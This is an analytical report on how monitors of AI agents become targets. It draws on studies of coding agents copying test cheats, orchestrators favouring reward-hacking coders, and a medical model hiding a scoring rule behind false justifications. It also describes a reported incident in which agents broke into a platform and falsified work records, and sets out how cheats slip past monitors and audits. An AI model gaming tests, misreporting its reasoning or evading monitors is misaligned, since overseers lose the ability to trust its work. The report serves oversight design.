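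Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Agents working in a team therefore don't inevitably copy cheating. The other commercial models all became more likely to cheat after seeing an accepted cheat. With GPT-5.6 Terra, for example, a single one raised the cheating rate from 17% to 58%.

The effect did not always last. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. On the second problem in the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

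Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and most used a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Every task was a programming problem with a test that agents could not pass honestly, which makes cheating more tempting than usual. The rates are therefore a poor estimate of how much cheating to expect in an ordinary software team.

Copying also makes a team's alarm rate less reliable. Suppose the software company's agents cheat in 1,000 of 10,000 submissions, and the monitor catches 90% of the tricks they might use every time and the other 10% never. If the agents all find their own tricks, the monitor flags about 900 cheats. If they all copy the same trick, there is a 90% chance that it flags all 1,000 and a 10% chance that it flags none. When it flags none, the only alarms are false ones on 2% of the 9,000 honest submissions, so the alarm rate is 1.8%, slightly lower than the 2% that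 a completely honest team would produce.

### Selection by an orchestrator

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* puts two of the models that learned to satisfy a leaky evaluator in teams with models that had not learned to cheat.

In one experiment, an orchestrator assigned each task to one of four coders and was told to get tasks solved correctly at low cost. It could see each coder's earlier submissions and how often those submissions had passed the leaky evaluator. For comparison, the researchers replaced the cheating coder with a version of the same model that had not been through the training. Several orchestrators gave more work to the cheating version, even when they had no information about cost or model size. These orchestrators had not started cheating themselves, but they relied on a pass rate that cheating had inflated.

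A small preference of this kind can compound. Suppose ten agents in the software team start with equal amounts of work. Nine are honest and pass 60% of their tasks, and one cheats whenever it gets stuck and passes 90%. If the orchestrator reassigns work each month in proportion to the number of tasks passed, the ratio of the cheater's work to everyone else's grows by half every month. After five months the cheater does 46% of the work. If the orchestrator preferred agents with few alarms, the same compounding would favour cheats that the monitor misses.

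The researchers also tested teams that combined several attempts at one task. A cheating coder and three honest ones each wrote a solution. Another model then saw all four solutions and their test results, but not who wrote each one, and produced the final version. When at least one honest coder had passed, the final version was a confirmed cheat less than 1% of the time. When the cheat was the only solution that passed, the results depended heavily on the combining model. Claude Opus 4.7 delivered a cheat in 23% of these cases with one of the cheating coders and 43% with the other. For Gemini 3.1 Pro the figures were 35% and 13%, while four of the 14 models never delivered one.

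Other coders copied the cheats too. When they could consult ten passing submissions that one cheating coder had written for other tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its submissions and GPT-5.5 in fewer than 1%. In Vaid's experiments, by contrast, the OpenAI models cheated and the Anthropic model did not. The two studies used different model versions and examined different kinds of cheating, so neither supports a general ranking of developers.

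### When cheating grows and when it dies out

Whether copied cheating spreads or disappears depends on how it competes with honest work. The paper models a chain of agents, each of which consults k passing submissions from the agent before it. Let x be the fraction of passing submissions that are cheats, θ the probability that an agent cheats after seeing exactly one cheat among the k, and u the probability that it passes when it has seen none. If x is small, an agent sees a cheat with a probability of about kx, so it produces one with a probability of about kxθ. Nearly all its other passes come from occasions when it saw no cheats. The fraction of cheats in the work it passes on is then approximately

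x′ = Rx, where R = kθ/u.

A small fraction of cheats grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if R is below 1, just as an infection spreads if each case causes more than one new case. Suppose each agent consults five submissions and, when one of them is a cheat, copies it 10% of the time. On easy tasks, which agents pass 80% of the time, R is 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63, so cheating dies out. On hard tasks, which they pass 20% of the time, R is 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, so cheating spreads. R is higher on hard tasks because agents produce less honest work to dilute the cheats, not because they are more willing to cheat.

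The theorem assumes that agents never cheat without an example, that they draw their examples at random, and that their responses stay the same along the chain. It describes only the early stage, so cheating that is already common may grow even if R is below 1. In real chains, responses changed. As cheats passed from one Gemini 3.1 Pro agent to the next on hard tasks, the comments justifying them became more frequent and more persuasive. The researchers estimated R at 3.40 (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34) with such comments and below 1 without them.

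They tested the theorem by adding correct solutions to the candidates agents could consult. The theorem predicted that cheating would stop growing when about 53% of the candidates were correct. Cheating grew in chains with no added solutions, persisted in chains with 36% correct solutions, and declined in chains with 53% or 69%. There were only three chains per condition, but the results fell in the predicted order.

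A monitor that removes submissions before other agents can read them changes the competition too. In the notation of the software team, a monitor with sensitivity *s* and false-alarm rate *f* lets through a share 1 − *s* of cheats and 1 − *f* of honest work, so R becomes

R(1 − *s*)/(1 − *f*).

With R at 3.40, a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, the result is about 0.35, and cheating dies out. If sensitivity falls to 19.6%, the result is 2.8 and cheating spreads. With the other values unchanged, cheating spreads whenever sensitivity is below about 71%. Lower sensitivity can therefore increase cheating as well as hide it, because the cheats that get through become examples for other agents. The formula applies only if rejected submissions are removed from the record. In Vaid's experiment they stayed in the record with a label, and a third of the agents that saw them cheated.

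A monitor can also inherit mistakes from the measure it is supposed to check. In one study, most AI reviewers approved more cheats when told that a submission had passed all its tests.

### Agreement in a medical committee

A monitor that reads a team's discussion may treat agreement among several agents as independent confirmation. *Agents Catching Agents* (Cajas Ordóñez, Munnangi and colleagues, 2026) tested how far agreement can mislead, using Gemini models that answered medical exam questions and interpreted X-rays. The researchers wrote the other committee members' contributions themselves. On the exam questions, varying irrelevant features, such as the order of the options, changed 5% to 16% of a model's answers. When two colleagues gave the same wrong answer, the model adopted it in 15 of 40 cases (38%). The researchers had picked wrong answers that the model did not give on its own,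 so the comparison rate was zero by design. In a separate test, one colleague gave an arbitrary wrong answer, and the model adopted it in none of 20 cases.

They then compared three ways of detecting that an agent had followed the other agents. A *gate* flags every case where the agent agrees with them. A *judge*, another model, reads the discussion. A *referee* repeats the question to the agent in private and flags the case if the answer changes.

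| Overseer | Exam questions: sensitivity | Exam questions: false-alarm rate | X-rays: sensitivity | X-rays: false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Judge | 93% | 0% | 100% | 94% |
| Referee | 100% | 11% | 79% | 13% |

The gate flagged every case on the exam questions, whether or not the agent had been influenced. The judge did very well on those questions but no better than the gate on X-rays, because it saw only the discussion and not the images. The referee was useful in both settings.

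Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues conclude that only a referee that does not depend on what agents report will catch this behaviour. Their figures support that for X-rays but not for exam questions, where the judge raised no false alarms and missed one case in 15. The referee caught every case on those questions, but that follows from the design, because asking agents in private repeats the comparison used to define adoption. A judge that could see the X-rays might have done much better on them. All the agents came from one family of models, and the 35 X-rays in the table came from only ten patients.

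The private question is still a good idea because it lets monitors compare what an agent did in the group with what it would have done alone. A transcript contains only what the agent did in the group. The software company could do something similar by giving an agent the same task without access to the shared record.

### Goodhart's law or imitation

Displacement is an example of Goodhart's law, because without the penalty the agents preferred the public channel. The orchestrator's preference for a cheating coder is another, because it depended on a misleading pass rate. The medical committee's wrong answers are not an example, since the agents were following their colleagues and had no score to gain by agreeing.

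A separate experiment in the same medical study is much closer to Goodhart's law. It introduced a scoring rule that gave full marks for a particular wrong answer. The model chose that answer for 11 of 40 exam questions and 134 of 211 X-rays. Its explanation mentioned the rule in only one of those 134 X-ray cases and gave a medical justification in the rest. A monitor that relied on agents' explanations would have missed nearly all of this.

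Vaid's results combine both effects, and the experiments make it possible to separate them roughly. Some agents read that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, which makes the tests a target. Some saw a teammate's cheat, which gives them something to imitate. The share that cheated was:

| | Not told that passing code is accepted | Told that passing code is accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No cheat in the record | 6% | 44% |
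| A cheat in the record | 64% | 96% |

The 44% figure comes from agents that had no example to copy, so imitation cannot explain it. The 64% figure comes from agents that had an example but no promise of acceptance. The differences between these figures are only a rough guide to the size of each effect, because the experiments were separate, their conditions differed slightly, and the agents in the 44% case worked alone. The experiments also don't fully separate the two effects, since even an agent that has heard nothing about acceptance may want its code to pass, and it can learn how from a teammate's cheat.

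Even if a company keeps its monitor's verdicts out of training and away from the orchestrator, agents can still copy a cheat they can read.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the scorer worked, not at stealing the answers. Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, much like the agents in Vaid's experiments. They also believed that the scorer would check the records of their work, and they looked for ways to falsify them. METR found small falsifications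 in about 7% of the records it examined, a real case of what Manheim calls input spoofing. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented this check.

Agents in the incident passed methods to one another and divided up the work, so they were clearly influenced by each other as well as by the score. It is harder to say how much of the cheating spread through this influence. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents were unlikely to find the messages unless they were already looking for a way to cheat. Many of them faced an impossible task and the same scorer, and might have tried to cheat even without hearing from another agent.

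## The people in a monitored system

People can turn a diagnostic into a target even if nobody trains an agent on it. Suppose the software company keeps its alarms out of training and away from the orchestrator, but starts judging the manager by how many alarms the team sets off each month. The manager can lower the count by repairing flawed tests or writing clearer instructions, so that the agents cheat less, but there are easier ways to lower it.

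At the start, the agents cheated in 1,000 of 10,000 monthly submissions, and the monitor raised 900 correct alarms and 180 false ones. Suppose the manager adds a line to the agents' prompts asking for short reasoning, and the monitor's sensitivity drops from 90% to 60%, leaving 600 correct alarms. The manager then reviews the alarms and removes the 180 false ones, which is legitimate, but also dismisses 240 of the correct ones by giving the agents the benefit of the doubt. The reported count has fallen from 1,080 to 360, but the agents still cheat 1,000 times a month.

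A manager whose pay depends on the alarms need not be dishonest to reduce them. Short reasoning saves money, and people disagree about which shortcuts count as cheating. The manager might also replace an agent that often sets off alarms with one that rarely does, without knowing whether the new one is more honest or just harder to read. A causal influence diagram would show an arrow from the alarms to the manager's pay, so the manager has an incentive to control the alarms even if the agents have none. Developers who keep revising a model until it passes a held-back test are in much the same position.

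### Paying for one task out of two

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the standard economic model of jobs like this. One of its examples is the proposal to pay teachers based on pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills on the test.

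In the model, a worker chooses how much effort t to put into each of several tasks. The effort costs the worker C(t) and is worth B(t) to the employer. The employer can't see the effort, only measures that depend on it and contain random error. It pays a fixed salary plus a bonus of α for each unit of a measure. Random error makes the worker's pay unpredictable, and a worker who dislikes risk wants compensation for that. The best contract therefore maximises

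B(t) − C(t) − ½r × (variance of pay),

where r is the worker's aversion to risk, and the worker responds to the bonus by choosing whatever effort suits the worker best.

If there are two tasks and the employer can measure only the first, the best bonus is

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on each task, and σ² is the variance of the measurement error. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly each task becomes more burdensome, and C₁₂ describes how much effort on one adds to the burden of the other. If C₁₂ is positive, the tasks compete, and the worker drops C₁₂/C₂₂ units of unmeasured work for each extra unit of measured work. The numerator subtracts the value of that lost work.

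Suppose the manager has two tasks. One is to reduce alarms by repairing their causes, which the company measures. The other is to search unflagged submissions for missed cheats, which it does not measure. On a fixed salary, the manager spends five half-days a week on each. Let u and v be the half-days added to repairs and to searching, and let the cost of this change to the manager be ½u² + ½v² + ½uv. The manager then gives up one half-day of searching for every two half-days added to repairs. If measurement is perfect and a half-day of repairs is worth 3 units of money to the company, different bonuses have these effects:

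| Bonus per half-day of repairs | Half-days on repairs | Half-days on searching | Net gain if a half-day of searching is worth 3 | Net gain if it is worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 7 | 4 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 0 | −6 |

The net gain is the change in value to the company minus the extra cost to the manager. When the two tasks are equally valuable, the best bonus is half of what the repairs are worth, and a bonus equal to their full value produces no net gain. When searching is worth twice as much as repairs, the best bonus is zero, even though the company can measure repairs perfectly and the manager responds strongly to money.

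Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a more extreme result for tasks that draw on a single pool of attention. In their example, a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes a renovation on time, but not the builder's courtesy or care over details. Any bonus for punctuality would lead the builder to focus only on finishing on time. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, a fixed wage is best, even for a builder who doesn't mind risk. This assumes that people will do some work without a bonus, which seems reasonable for most jobs.

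A bonus for one task can also increase effort on another. If investigating alarms taught the manager where to look for missed cheats, C₁₂ could be negative, and a bonus for repairs would encourage searching as well. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that an employer should put easily measured tasks into one job and hard-to-measure tasks into another, with strong bonuses only for the first. The software company could pay one person bonuses for repairs and give another a fixed salary to look for cheats the monitor misses.

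Some evidence on how firms pay people fits the model. In the electronics industry, the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own sales staff instead of using independent agents on commission was how hard it was to measure individual sales. In fast food, franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales revenue after royalties, while managers of similar company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute the difference to who owns the restaurant's long-term value, which is hard to measure and which a manager chasing short-term sales could damage.

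In the example with two tasks, only useful repairs improved the measure. The model also allows for activities that improve a measure without benefiting the employer, such as manipulating accounts. Reclassifying an alarm is another such activity. It takes a minute and prevents no cheating, so a strong bonus for a low alarm count would lead employees to do it often.

### The same model with an AI agent as the worker

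Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this model to AI agents and conclude that reward hacking is "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". They describe an agent's output by N qualities, such as accuracy, clarity and safety, of which the evaluation covers only K. The agent has limited resources to divide among them. Each quality i has a true value w_i to the developer, and each quality that the evaluation covers also has a weight r_i in the reward. The agent behaves as if a covered quality were worth

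λr_i + (1 − λ)w_i

and an uncovered one only (1 − λ)w_i. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the agent's behaviour follows the evaluation instead of the developer's real aims.

Suppose two qualities are equally valuable, each equal to the square root of the effort spent on it, and the evaluation covers only one, at its true value. If λ is one half, the agent spends 80% of its effort on the covered quality, although an even split would be best. Wang and Huang prove that uncovered qualities always get too little effort in this kind of model. They add that developers can often calculate the reward weights in advance, which is rarely possible with human pay. Developers can then predict which qualities an agent will neglect.

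The proof is correct given these weights, but the weights do not follow from the paper's axioms, which Wang and Huang think no alignment researcher should deny. The axiom of finite evaluation requires only that the evaluation produce fewer numbers than there are qualities. A single score equal to the total true value satisfies that axiom and causes no distortion. The result also depends on the assumption that some qualities have no weight in the reward. Wang and Huang argue that a single score allows an agent to improve in only one direction, but this does no harm if the direction is the right one. Nobody has a score equal to the total true value of complicated work, so the assumption is probably true of most real evaluations. Neth's argument against proxies relies on a similar assumption.

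In the model, qualities also compete for a fixed budget, and each requires separate effort. But a coding agent that checks its program more carefully may improve both its test results and the reliability of parts that no test covers. Wang and Huang accept that such overlaps reduce the distortion, though they expect some distortion to remain.

Their second main result concerns agents with many tools. Ten tools form 45 pairs and a hundred tools form 4,950, and each pair that interacts can go wrong in its own way. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of qualities it covers shrinks towards zero. Wang and Huang conclude that hacking becomes more severe without limit. However, they never prove that lower coverage means a larger loss, and in their own model it need not. Extending the example to more equally valuable qualities, with the evaluation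 still covering only one, gives these losses:

| Number of qualities | Best possible total | Loss if λ is 0.5 | Loss if λ is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 2.24 | 0.11 | 1.24 |
| 101 | 10.05 | 0.05 | 9.05 |

With λ at 0.5, the agent still cares somewhat about the 100 uncovered qualities and divides most of its effort among them, so the one covered quality can't distort its effort much. The loss grows without limit if the agent cares only about its score (λ = 1), but the paper assumes λ is below 1. How much an agent cares about the real goal may therefore matter more than how many qualities the evaluation covers.

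The theorem is also about neglect, whereas many of the cheats in earlier experiments attacked the scoring itself. Wang and Huang prove that some distortion remains for as long as an agent follows a reward that omits something valuable and has to divide limited resources between what the reward covers and what it omits. They also discuss agents that make their work harder to evaluate, and conjecture that this starts to benefit agents above some level of capability, but they have not proved the conjecture or tested the model on real agents.

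### A state test and a national test

Texas schools provide a large-scale comparison between a measure with rewards attached and one without. From 1994, the state tested pupils in most grades with the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS). Pupils had to pass it to graduate from high school, and the scores affected teachers' and principals' evaluations and, in some cases, their pay. Scores rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle".

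*What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared these gains with Texas's results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of pupils and gives no results for individual pupils or schools. Teachers gave the TAAS to their own classes, while trained administrators gave the NAEP.

Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores in Texas rose on the NAEP by 0.13 standard deviations for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour, much as they did nationally. On the TAAS, the gains for different groups ranged from 0.31 to 0.49. In fourth-grade mathematics, Texas improved by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations on the NAEP, well above the national trend, but its TAAS gains were larger. The gap between Black and white pupils narrowed sharply on the TAAS but widened slightly on the NAEP, and by 1998 it was about half as large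 on the TAAS as on the NAEP.

Klein and colleagues did not establish the cause, but they considered narrow preparation for the test plausible, because the state published each year's questions and the next year's looked much the same. Some schools had hired outside contractors to help raise scores, as the Texarkana programme had done. Pupils may try less hard on a test without consequences, but that would not explain the smaller NAEP gains if it was equally true every year.

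The paper appeared two weeks before a presidential election in which the governor of Texas was a candidate, and critics attacked it on several grounds. One was a smaller study in the same paper, which gave other tests to about 2,000 pupils at 20 schools. Across those schools, average TAAS mathematics scores had almost no correlation with scores on another mathematics test (0.02). They also had a slightly positive correlation with poverty (0.13), when one would expect a strongly negative one. In *What Do Klein et al. Tell Us About Test Scores in Texas?*, Toenjes (2005) found the expected negative correlation with poverty (−0.55) across 2,825 schools, so the 20 schools were clearly unrepresentative. In their *Response*, Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2005) pointed out that they had warned against generalising from those schools, and that the comparison of TAAS and NAEP used statewide data.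 Toenjes's calculation therefore does not affect that comparison.

Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* raises the more serious objection that pupils should be expected to improve faster on a test that follows their state's curriculum. It also contrasts the paper with another study from the same research organisation, RAND, which had praised Texas's progress on the NAEP. That study used more NAEP tests and adjusted for pupils' backgrounds. The two studies differ on how unusual Texas's progress was, but the TAAS could have exaggerated that progress even if it was good.

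Later work supports part of the curriculum objection. Jacob (2007), in *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, found that scores on high-stakes tests had risen faster than NAEP scores in several states. Jacob also examined individual questions from NAEP and the Texas test, the TAAS. Differences in the skills and formats the two tests covered explained the larger TAAS gains in fourth grade but not in eighth. Even the fourth-grade finding is compatible with the multitask model, which predicts that schools under pressure will concentrate on the skills that count toward test scores.

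Schools can also raise an average by changing who takes the test. According to *Accountability Texas-style* (2012), schools in one large urban district disproportionately kept low-achieving pupils out of the TAAS, partly through special-education and language exemptions. The district's gains in the elementary grades did not appear on a low-stakes test. A manager who moves the hardest tasks to a project the monitor doesn't cover would lower the alarm rate in the same way.

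The pressure on schools also did some good. Education Next's *When Does Accountability Work?* reports that low-scoring pupils did significantly better on a high-stakes mathematics exam if their school was at risk of a low rating. The study followed pupils into adulthood and found mixed effects on college graduation and earnings. A target can improve what people do and still exaggerate the improvement, which is why Klein and colleagues recommended "audit testing", occasionally using an outside test to check the official one.

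### Reports kept apart from punishment

Schools had little to gain from manipulating the NAEP, but when a monitor depends on people reporting their own mistakes, they have a reason to say nothing. American aviation deals with this through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others report hazards and their own errors. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), created the programme in 1975 and soon handed the reports to NASA, which has no power to punish anyone.

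The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), an advisory circular, sets out two protections, the first of which is confidentiality. NASA removes everything that could identify the reporter or other people involved, and it returns the part of the form that has the reporter's name and keeps no copy. The FAA does not ask NASA for identities and may not use the reports in enforcement. The exceptions are reports of crimes and accidents, which NASA passes on with the names included.

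The second protection applies if the FAA learns of a violation from another source. It can still find that the person broke the rules, but it imposes no fine and does not suspend the person's licence if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years.
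- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

Some air traffic controllers come under a different programme with its own rules. NASA also bars the system's analysts and managers from continuing to work for the FAA, airlines or similar organisations, so the people who read the reports do not work for anyone the reports might embarrass.

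This arrangement separates reports from punishment but still lets the FAA act on them. If several pilots report that a runway sign is confusing, the FAA can replace the sign without finding out who misread it. But the number of reports is a poor measure of safety, because it depends both on how often things go wrong and on how willing people are to report them. The waiver probably affects the mix of reports too, since a pilot who expects somebody else to reveal a mistake has an extra reason to report it.

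A bonus for low counts creates the opposite incentive. Suppose a factory with 20 injuries a month pays everyone on a shift a bonus for each month with few recorded injuries. A worker who reports a sprained wrist may cost colleagues their bonus. If workers used to report 16 of the 20 injuries and now report 6, recorded injuries have fallen by more than 60% although the factory is no safer. The software company would create the same incentive if it asked its engineers to report cheating and then judged their teams by the number of reports.

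### Mistaking the measure for the goal

A manager who reclassifies alarms to earn a bonus presumably knows that the alarm count differs from the amount of cheating. People can also lose sight of the difference. The accounting researchers Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and Bill Tayler called this *surrogation* in 2012. For example, a manager whose job is to increase customer satisfaction may come to treat survey scores as if they were customer satisfaction.

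Researchers found that managers tended to choose whatever maximised a measure, even where this worked against the strategy the measure stood for. Paying them according to the measure strengthened the tendency, though less so when their pay depended on several measures. But greed alone doesn't explain the tendency, because it remained when the researchers removed the incentive, and even when maximising the measure cost the managers money.

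A later experiment by Tayler, Paul Black and others is closer to the software company's situation. The researchers gave managers a measure and told them that it affected their pay no more or less than other measures did. Having the measure was enough to cause some surrogation. Even if a company keeps alarms out of pay and training, its manager might start to aim for a low alarm rate because that number is on the chart every morning. None of this research was about people supervising AI agents, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

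Other experiments suggest ways to reduce surrogation. Managers were less prone to it if they had helped choose the strategy, though discussing the strategy without helping to choose it did not seem to help. In research by Jeremiah Bentley, letting people explain their decisions in writing reduced both surrogation and the distortion in their decisions. A manager who must explain why the alarm rate fell would at least have to consider whether the monitor had become less sensitive.

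### Ranking staff by their use of AI

In 2026, some technology companies began to treat employees' use of AI as a sign of good work. They measured it in tokens, the pieces of text that models process. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad* that Meta held an internal competition that rewarded token use. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that run these models, said something was wrong if an engineer who was paid $500,000 was not using $250,000 worth of tokens.

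Employees responded by maximising their use of AI to impress managers and co-workers (Mousicos, 2026, *What is Tokenmaxxing*). One executive privately estimated that spending on tokens had risen from $20,000 in December to $1 million in July, but still didn't want people to stop (Lichtenberg, 2026, *'You just hired a million bad employees'*). One Microsoft employee reportedly spent $28,000 in 28 days (Landymore, 2026, *Microsoft Tokenmaxxing King Spent $28,000 on AI in a Single Month*). O'Brien describes costs that rose without a similar rise in productivity.

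When nobody competed on token use, it may have been a reasonable sign of who was learning to work with AI. But it measures what goes into the work, and an employee can raise it at the company's expense by leaving agents running overnight. High spending does not prove that people did this, because using a team of agents productively is also expensive. The reports are good evidence that companies made token use a target and that spending grew quickly, but much weaker evidence of how much of the use was pointless.

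*Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June, Amazon had scrapped its leaderboard of AI use, and Meta, Uber and AT&T were limiting how much AI their staff could use. A token limit is also a target, and an employee close to it can use fewer tokens by choosing a setting with less written reasoning, which leaves the monitor less to read.

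## How to design a monitor and check that it still works

A monitor's reports are useless if nobody acts on them, but acting on them can turn the monitor into a target. The Year 1 Phonics Check, a reading test in British schools, helps identify children at risk of reading difficulties. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, describes how the test quickly became a way to grade teachers and schools, while adding almost nothing to teachers' existing assessments.

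Manheim recommends that organisations mostly use measures as feedback, instead of attaching rewards to them or abandoning them. A driver can rarely tell what is wrong with a car from the noise of its engine, but the noise is a good reason to look under the bonnet. Similarly, an alarm can be a reason to investigate. If the investigation confirms that an agent cheated, the company still has to decide what to do.

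### Four responses to an alarm

The software company could respond to a confirmed cheat in at least four ways:

| Response | Effect on later behaviour | Pressure on the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the action | None, unless the agent can try again | Low |
| Repair the task or its scoring | Removes the reward for that cheat, whether or not the monitor flags it | Low |
| Discard the model | Makes models that pass more common, up to a limit | Moderate, and higher with each round |
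| Retrain on the flagged cases | Makes flagged behaviour rarer, through honesty or concealment | High |

This ranking is an inference from the experiments described so far, not the result of a direct comparison.

Blocking an action creates little pressure only if the agent can't keep trying. If a monitor catches 90% of cheats, an agent with five independent attempts has about a 41% chance of getting at least one past it. The company can avoid this by handing the blocked task to a person.

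The way training handles blocked submissions can also teach an agent to evade the monitor. Counting them as failures turns the alarm into a penalty. If only the blocked submissions are dropped from the training data, training still reinforces the cheats that the monitor missed. It is safer to drop every attempt at that task, flagged or not, until somebody repairs the test.

Repairing the test is usually the best response, but it can lower the monitor's sensitivity. Suppose agents cheat in 1,000 of 10,000 submissions, using ten tricks equally often, and the monitor always catches nine of the tricks and never the tenth. If the company repairs the flaws behind those nine, and the agents don't switch to the tenth, only 100 cheats remain, but the monitor can't detect any of them. Its sensitivity has fallen from 90% to zero, and the company needs a different monitor even though no agent has learned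 to hide anything.

When a company discards models that fail a test, the selection pressure depends on how it produces the next ones. If the attempts are independent and 18% pass, the test can make any kind of model at most 5.6 times as common. If each new model is a modified copy of the last one that passed, the factors multiply, and after three rounds the limit is about 170 times.

Retraining agents on flagged cases puts the most pressure on a monitor. It made some agents honest but taught others to hide their cheating, so a company should do it only if it has evidence about the agents' conduct that doesn't come from the monitor.

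### Giving the score less weight than it seems to deserve

A company may accept some pressure but still want to limit it. Suppose it gives each agent a trust score based on the monitor's readings, and lets agents with higher scores access more sensitive code. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) analyses how strongly such decisions should depend on a score that agents can manipulate.

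In their model, an agent has a true quality η, which here is its trustworthiness, and a gaming ability γ. The company gives the score a weight β, and agents respond by raising their scores in proportion to that weight. An agent's score is

x = η + mβγ,

where m describes how easy the score is to manipulate. The company grants access y = βx + β₀, where β₀ is a constant, and wants y to be as close to η as possible. Suppose that η and γ are uncorrelated, that both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and that m is 1. With the best constant, the average squared error is then

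(1 − β)² + β⁴.

The first term is the error from responding too weakly to real differences between agents, and the second is the error from responding to their gaming. Different weights give these results:

| Weight on the score | Share of the variation in scores that reflects true quality | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | 74% | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 68% | 0.32 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.00 |

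A company that studied the scores before they had any consequences would find them perfectly accurate and give them a weight of 1. The agents would then start gaming the scores, and the company's decisions would be no better than if it had ignored them. If the company kept re-estimating the best weight from new data, it would eventually settle at 0.68. That weight is the best one for the data the agents are producing at that point, but a weight of 0.59 gives a smaller error.

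Lowering the weight slightly from around 0.68 helps because agents game the score less when it matters less, which makes the scores noticeably more informative. The lower weight itself loses almost no accuracy, because the company is already making the best use of the scores near 0.68.

The company has to commit to the lower weight. Once it has set the weight at 0.59, a weight of 0.74 will appear more accurate on the new data, and a manager who looks only at accuracy will want to raise the weight. If agents expect this, they will game more from the start. Competition also makes commitment difficult. A single university that gave admission tests less weight than seemed justified would choose its students less accurately and do little to reduce test preparation.

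The recommended reduction is fairly small. When quality and gaming ability are uncorrelated, the best weight is always at least 79% of the weight that repeated re-estimation would reach. The result also depends on several assumptions:

- Decisions depend on the score in a straight line, and agents respond to the weight in proportion.
- Agents differ in gaming ability. If they all gamed equally, the company could subtract the same amount from every score.
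- Gaming is pure waste and says nothing that the company wants to know. In the example, if gaming ability made up more than about 38% of what the company wanted to match, it should raise the weight above the re-estimated one.
- The company cares only about accurate decisions. If a higher weight also led agents to do better work, the recommendation could reverse.

The last assumption matters most for a monitor, because some agents may respond to alarms by behaving honestly, and a lower weight gives them less reason to. The assumption about differences is of limited help to a company whose agents are all copies of one model. Copies should be about equally good at gaming, but an alarm rate can't fall below zero, so if every agent reaches zero, the company can't recover the differences by subtraction. Frankel and Kartik show that a limit of this kind can also justify a lower weight.

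They also suggest reducing the weight most for evidence that is easiest to manipulate. A credit score, for example, should rely more on the length of a borrower's credit history than on current borrowing, if the history is harder to manipulate. The software company could similarly give more weight to the operating system's records than to agents' summaries of their own work.

### Secrecy, randomisation, diversification and later specification

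Manheim describes several other ways to make a measure harder to game. All have drawbacks, and some become much less useful when agents share information.

*Secrecy* prevents agents from aiming at the measure. They must still understand the underlying goal, because otherwise the rewards will seem arbitrary and won't motivate them. Among people, secrecy damages trust, and they tend to work out the measure as they see who gets rewarded. Managers whose performance depends on the results may also leak it. Manheim thinks secrecy works best for a measure that is used once and then changed, like an exam with new questions each year, although knowing the usual kinds of question still helps students.

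Agents that share information can quickly work out what a secret monitor misses. Suppose there are twenty possible tricks, and an agent can see whether the monitor blocks a submission. An agent working alone needs twenty attempts to find out which tricks get through, while twenty agents with a shared file need one attempt each. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect even if the agents never communicate, because the results of thousands of attempts all change the same model.

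*Randomisation* is more reliable. If the company chooses which submissions to audit after the agents finish them, and nothing the agents can read predicts the choice, sharing information doesn't help them avoid an audit. Random assignment also lets the company compare measures afterwards. However, people in a workplace may think it unfair, and random weights match the real goal less well than carefully chosen ones.

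Repeated attempts weaken randomisation too. Suppose the company has three monitors and picks one at random for each submission. A cheat that fools only one of them gets through a third of the time, but an agent that can submit it five times has an 87% chance of getting it through at least once. If the verdicts affect training, the model also learns from the average over all three monitors, so all three are still part of the training target.

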